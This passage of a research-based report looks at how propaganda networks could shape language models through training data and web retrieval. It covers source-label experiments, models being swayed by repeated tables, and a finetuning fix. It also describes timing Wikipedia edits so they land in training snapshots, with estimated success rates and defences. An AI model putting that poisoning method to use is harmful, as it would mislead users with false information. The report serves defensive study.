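A source's record of accuracy could also outweigh contrary evidence. When the more reliable source was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on that source's false definitions than on the other source's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. A site that publishes mostly accurate text, such as the Social Design Agency's planned copy of Wikipedia, could exploit this.

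New sites might not need a record. On one test, the model learned definitions better from a completely unfamiliar source than from the source with a good record. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the source with the good record did better when they combined the two stages of training.

In these experiments, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could therefore mislead a model by seeming consistent. A hundred sites that copy one another would also seem consistent.

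Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labeling useful text can greatly improve how well a model stores the facts in it. They trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text was about people who each came up 100 times, and the rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never came up. The filler cut the models' capacity for facts about the first group by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of each useful biography, much as a developer might add a website's address, the filler cut that capacity by only a factor of two.

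The labelled biographies were useful because their facts recurred, and the experiment included no false versions of them. A propaganda network that repeats the same stories under one address might therefore look like a source worth learning from. However, filler about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did not impair the model's learning of the useful facts, so a campaign that repeats a few stories may not interfere much with what a model learns about unrelated subjects.

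Labels also make training on real web text more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights did as well on general tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the labels helped by marking which pages came from the same site, and the model didn't need a recognisable name such as Wikipedia.

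The trained model did associate particular names with particular kinds of text. It scored 60.9 per cent on a common-sense test when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing much less toxic.

It's less clear whether a simple "trusted" label would be enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with either full web addresses or detailed quality scores needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Quality scores with only three levels made no noticeable difference. However, the dataset had already excluded low-scoring pages, so the three levels only separated good pages from better ones. A label that separated news agencies from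 propaganda sites might be more useful.

None of these experiments gave a model conflicting accounts of a real event, and labels alone wouldn't resolve such a conflict. In the explosion example, the model could learn that trusted sources blame a leak and other sites blame sabotage. If a user asked about the cause without mentioning a source, the model might still give the more common answer. So the developer would also have to train it to answer as the trusted sources would, probably in post-training. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training.

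### Ignoring repetition when reading

A chatbot that searches the web may find the same claim on several pages and have to decide how much weight to give the repetition. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that models mostly favoured the page most relevant to the question and largely ignored whether it had scientific references or a neutral tone. The researchers did not tell the models where the pages came from.

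Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added that information. They showed 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. To measure the influence of the sources, they calculated

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks table A's answer. If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises P(A) from 50 to 60 per cent, the preference for the government is 10 percentage points. Across the models, government sources ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last.

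Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers compared a claim from a government source with a rival claim from social media, presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.90 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points |
| One table naming two users | 6.17 points |

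All the models came to prefer the social media claim in both cases with two tables, but they still preferred the government's claim when one table named two users. A second copy of the text therefore mattered much more than a second user. This is a problem for any chatbot that reads several Pravda pages copied from the same Telegram post.

Schuster and colleagues then told the models to consider the sources' credibility and not to be influenced by repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Another small test suggests that such requests have limited value. In *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to judge the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

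Finetuning worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained it to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. The training loss was

L = 0.2 × D(original, copy | no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term kept the model's existing source preferences in place, and the second penalised it for changing its answer because of repetition.

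The researchers trained the model on newspapers and individuals, then used a prompt about credibility to test it on government and social media sources. When a government claim competed with a repeated claim with no named source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated claim came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

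These results come from one small model and invented facts. The copies were also in the prompt, where the model can compare them directly. In pretraining, copies are scattered among trillions of tokens, and each one can change the weights. The experiment doesn't show that the method would make a model discount a claim it had seen 200 times in training.

The finetuning also preserves the model's existing preferences, whether or not they are sensible. Trusting the government over a newspaper makes sense for a birth record, but much less sense when Russia's defence ministry claims to have captured a Ukrainian village.

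### Getting claims into trusted sources

Any system that favours trusted sources gives propagandists a reason to get their material into those sources. Many respectable websites already link to the Pravda network, apparently without knowing what it is. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. The analysts judged that 81 per cent of these pages treated the Pravda article as credible. Another 11 per cent mentioned its Russian origin but not the influence operation behind it, and only 3 per cent explained the operation properly. The remaining 5 per cent had the link in a peripheral place, such as the comments.

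More than three quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, a broad category that included personal blogs. But outlets including *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* also treated a Pravda article as a legitimate source.

ISD classified how the pages presented the links but did not check how many pages repeated a false claim. The Pravda sites copy a lot of ordinary news, so a journalist might link to one for an accurate quotation. But when a trusted outlet repeats a false claim, a model would learn it with that outlet's label and weight.

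Wikipedia has the same problem. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. The Russian edition had 922 of them, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. Most of the links went to crimea-news, one of the network's older sites, and many of the Russian pages were biographies or accounts of local politics. Some editors may therefore have just been looking for a source on a minor local subject. The links show that Pravda sites can get past Wikipedia's editors, but not that anyone added them to influence models.

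Attackers might not need their edits to last. Many developers get Wikipedia's text from snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could predict when the snapshot software would copy a given English article, usually to within about 30 minutes, because the software copied articles in order and at a steady pace. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

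Carlini and colleagues used past edits to estimate that an attacker could get false text into the Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The team made no edits, and an attempt on this scale would probably fail because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. But a propagandist might need to change only a few articles, and could try again at the next snapshot.

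Wikipedia could make this kind of attack much harder. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't predict when to edit an article, and editors would catch about 90 per cent of malicious edits in time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. According to Carlini and colleagues, when editors catch a bad edit, they reverse it within five minutes about 50 per cent of the time and within a day about 90 per cent of the time.

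These defences wouldn't stop edits that follow Wikipedia's rules. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. They trained one copy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the edited sections and another on unrelated Wikipedia text. The first copy was better at predicting animal welfare text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, was 32 per cent lower (8.4 against 12.4).

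This is weak evidence that such edits change what chatbots tell people. The researchers, who disclose ties to animal welfare organisations, acknowledge that they measured prediction, not conversation. Their methods section also appears to describe testing the models on the same text they were trained on, although the abstract calls it "held-out". They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But it could be far weaker than that, because the edited sections made up all of the first copy's additional training text and would be a tiny part of a leading model's training data.

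Trusting a claim only if many websites agree on it would backfire against saturation, because a saturation campaign aims to put the same claim on many sites. Carlini and colleagues suggest this defence for captioned images, since an attacker would have to alter many sites at once. Against saturation, developers would have to count independent sources, which means finding out who owns each site and where its text came from.

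Weighting by domain name would also give a stranger's comment the same weight as the article above it. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but this would penalise Wikipedia too.

### Whose values should count for more?

Developers can justify giving a source more weight on factual questions by checking its past claims. If a newspaper reported that a village had fallen when it hadn't, that counts against the newspaper. No comparable check can show whether a newspaper gives the right importance to liberty or social order, so developers who gave its editorials more weight would only be expressing a preference for its values.

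Credibility ratings can also indirectly shape a model's values. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares image-reading models' judgements of news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and warns that these ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who weighted sources by these ratings would also give more influence to the political and moral assumptions of the highly rated outlets.

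Schuster and colleagues also argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that special interests can capture an institution, and that members of marginalised groups may sometimes be more credible than the official view.

Balance among viewpoints is hard to define. If every viewpoint gets an equal share of the text, someone has to decide what counts as a separate viewpoint. Supporters of one of two viewpoints could raise their share from half to three quarters by presenting it as three different positions. Weighting viewpoints by how many people hold them avoids this problem, but surveys are unreliable where people are afraid to answer honestly, and majorities sometimes favour persecuting a minority. Balance is also the wrong aim for settled facts such as the Bucha massacre, where denials shouldn't get as much weight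 as the evidence that it happened.

A more workable aim is to limit how much influence any one publisher can gain by publishing more. Suppose that 20 independent publishers each have ten articles about a proposed law and a propaganda network has 2,000. Without a limit, the network supplies 91 per cent of the text. If each owner's output counts as ten articles at most, the network's share falls to 10 out of 210, or about 5 per cent. The developer doesn't have to decide who is right about the law, and the network's opinion still gets some weight.

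Such a limit works only if developers know who owns what. If the same network posed as 50 separate owners, it would still supply 500 of 700 counted articles, or 71 per cent. A limit would also miss much of the Chinese state's influence, because official wording appears on the websites of so many unrelated organisations. And it could penalise a newspaper that had done most of the original reporting on a subject, so developers might apply it more strictly to opinion than to news.

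Source labels can also help a model handle disagreement, because it can learn who holds which view instead of averaging them all together. *MAPLE* (2026) tested models trained on news text, using questions whose valid answers differ by place. Keeping information about the text's origin helped modestly but consistently, and most of the benefit probably came from the web address. A model trained this way might describe more accurately how newspapers in two countries see the same protest.

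The developer would still have to decide what the assistant should say when someone asks for its own judgement. Even if the training data is balanced, post-training can introduce a lean, as it did with Qwen 2.5. Developers who want balance on contested moral and political questions need to test the finished assistant and publish the weights they used to balance the training data, so that others can challenge them.
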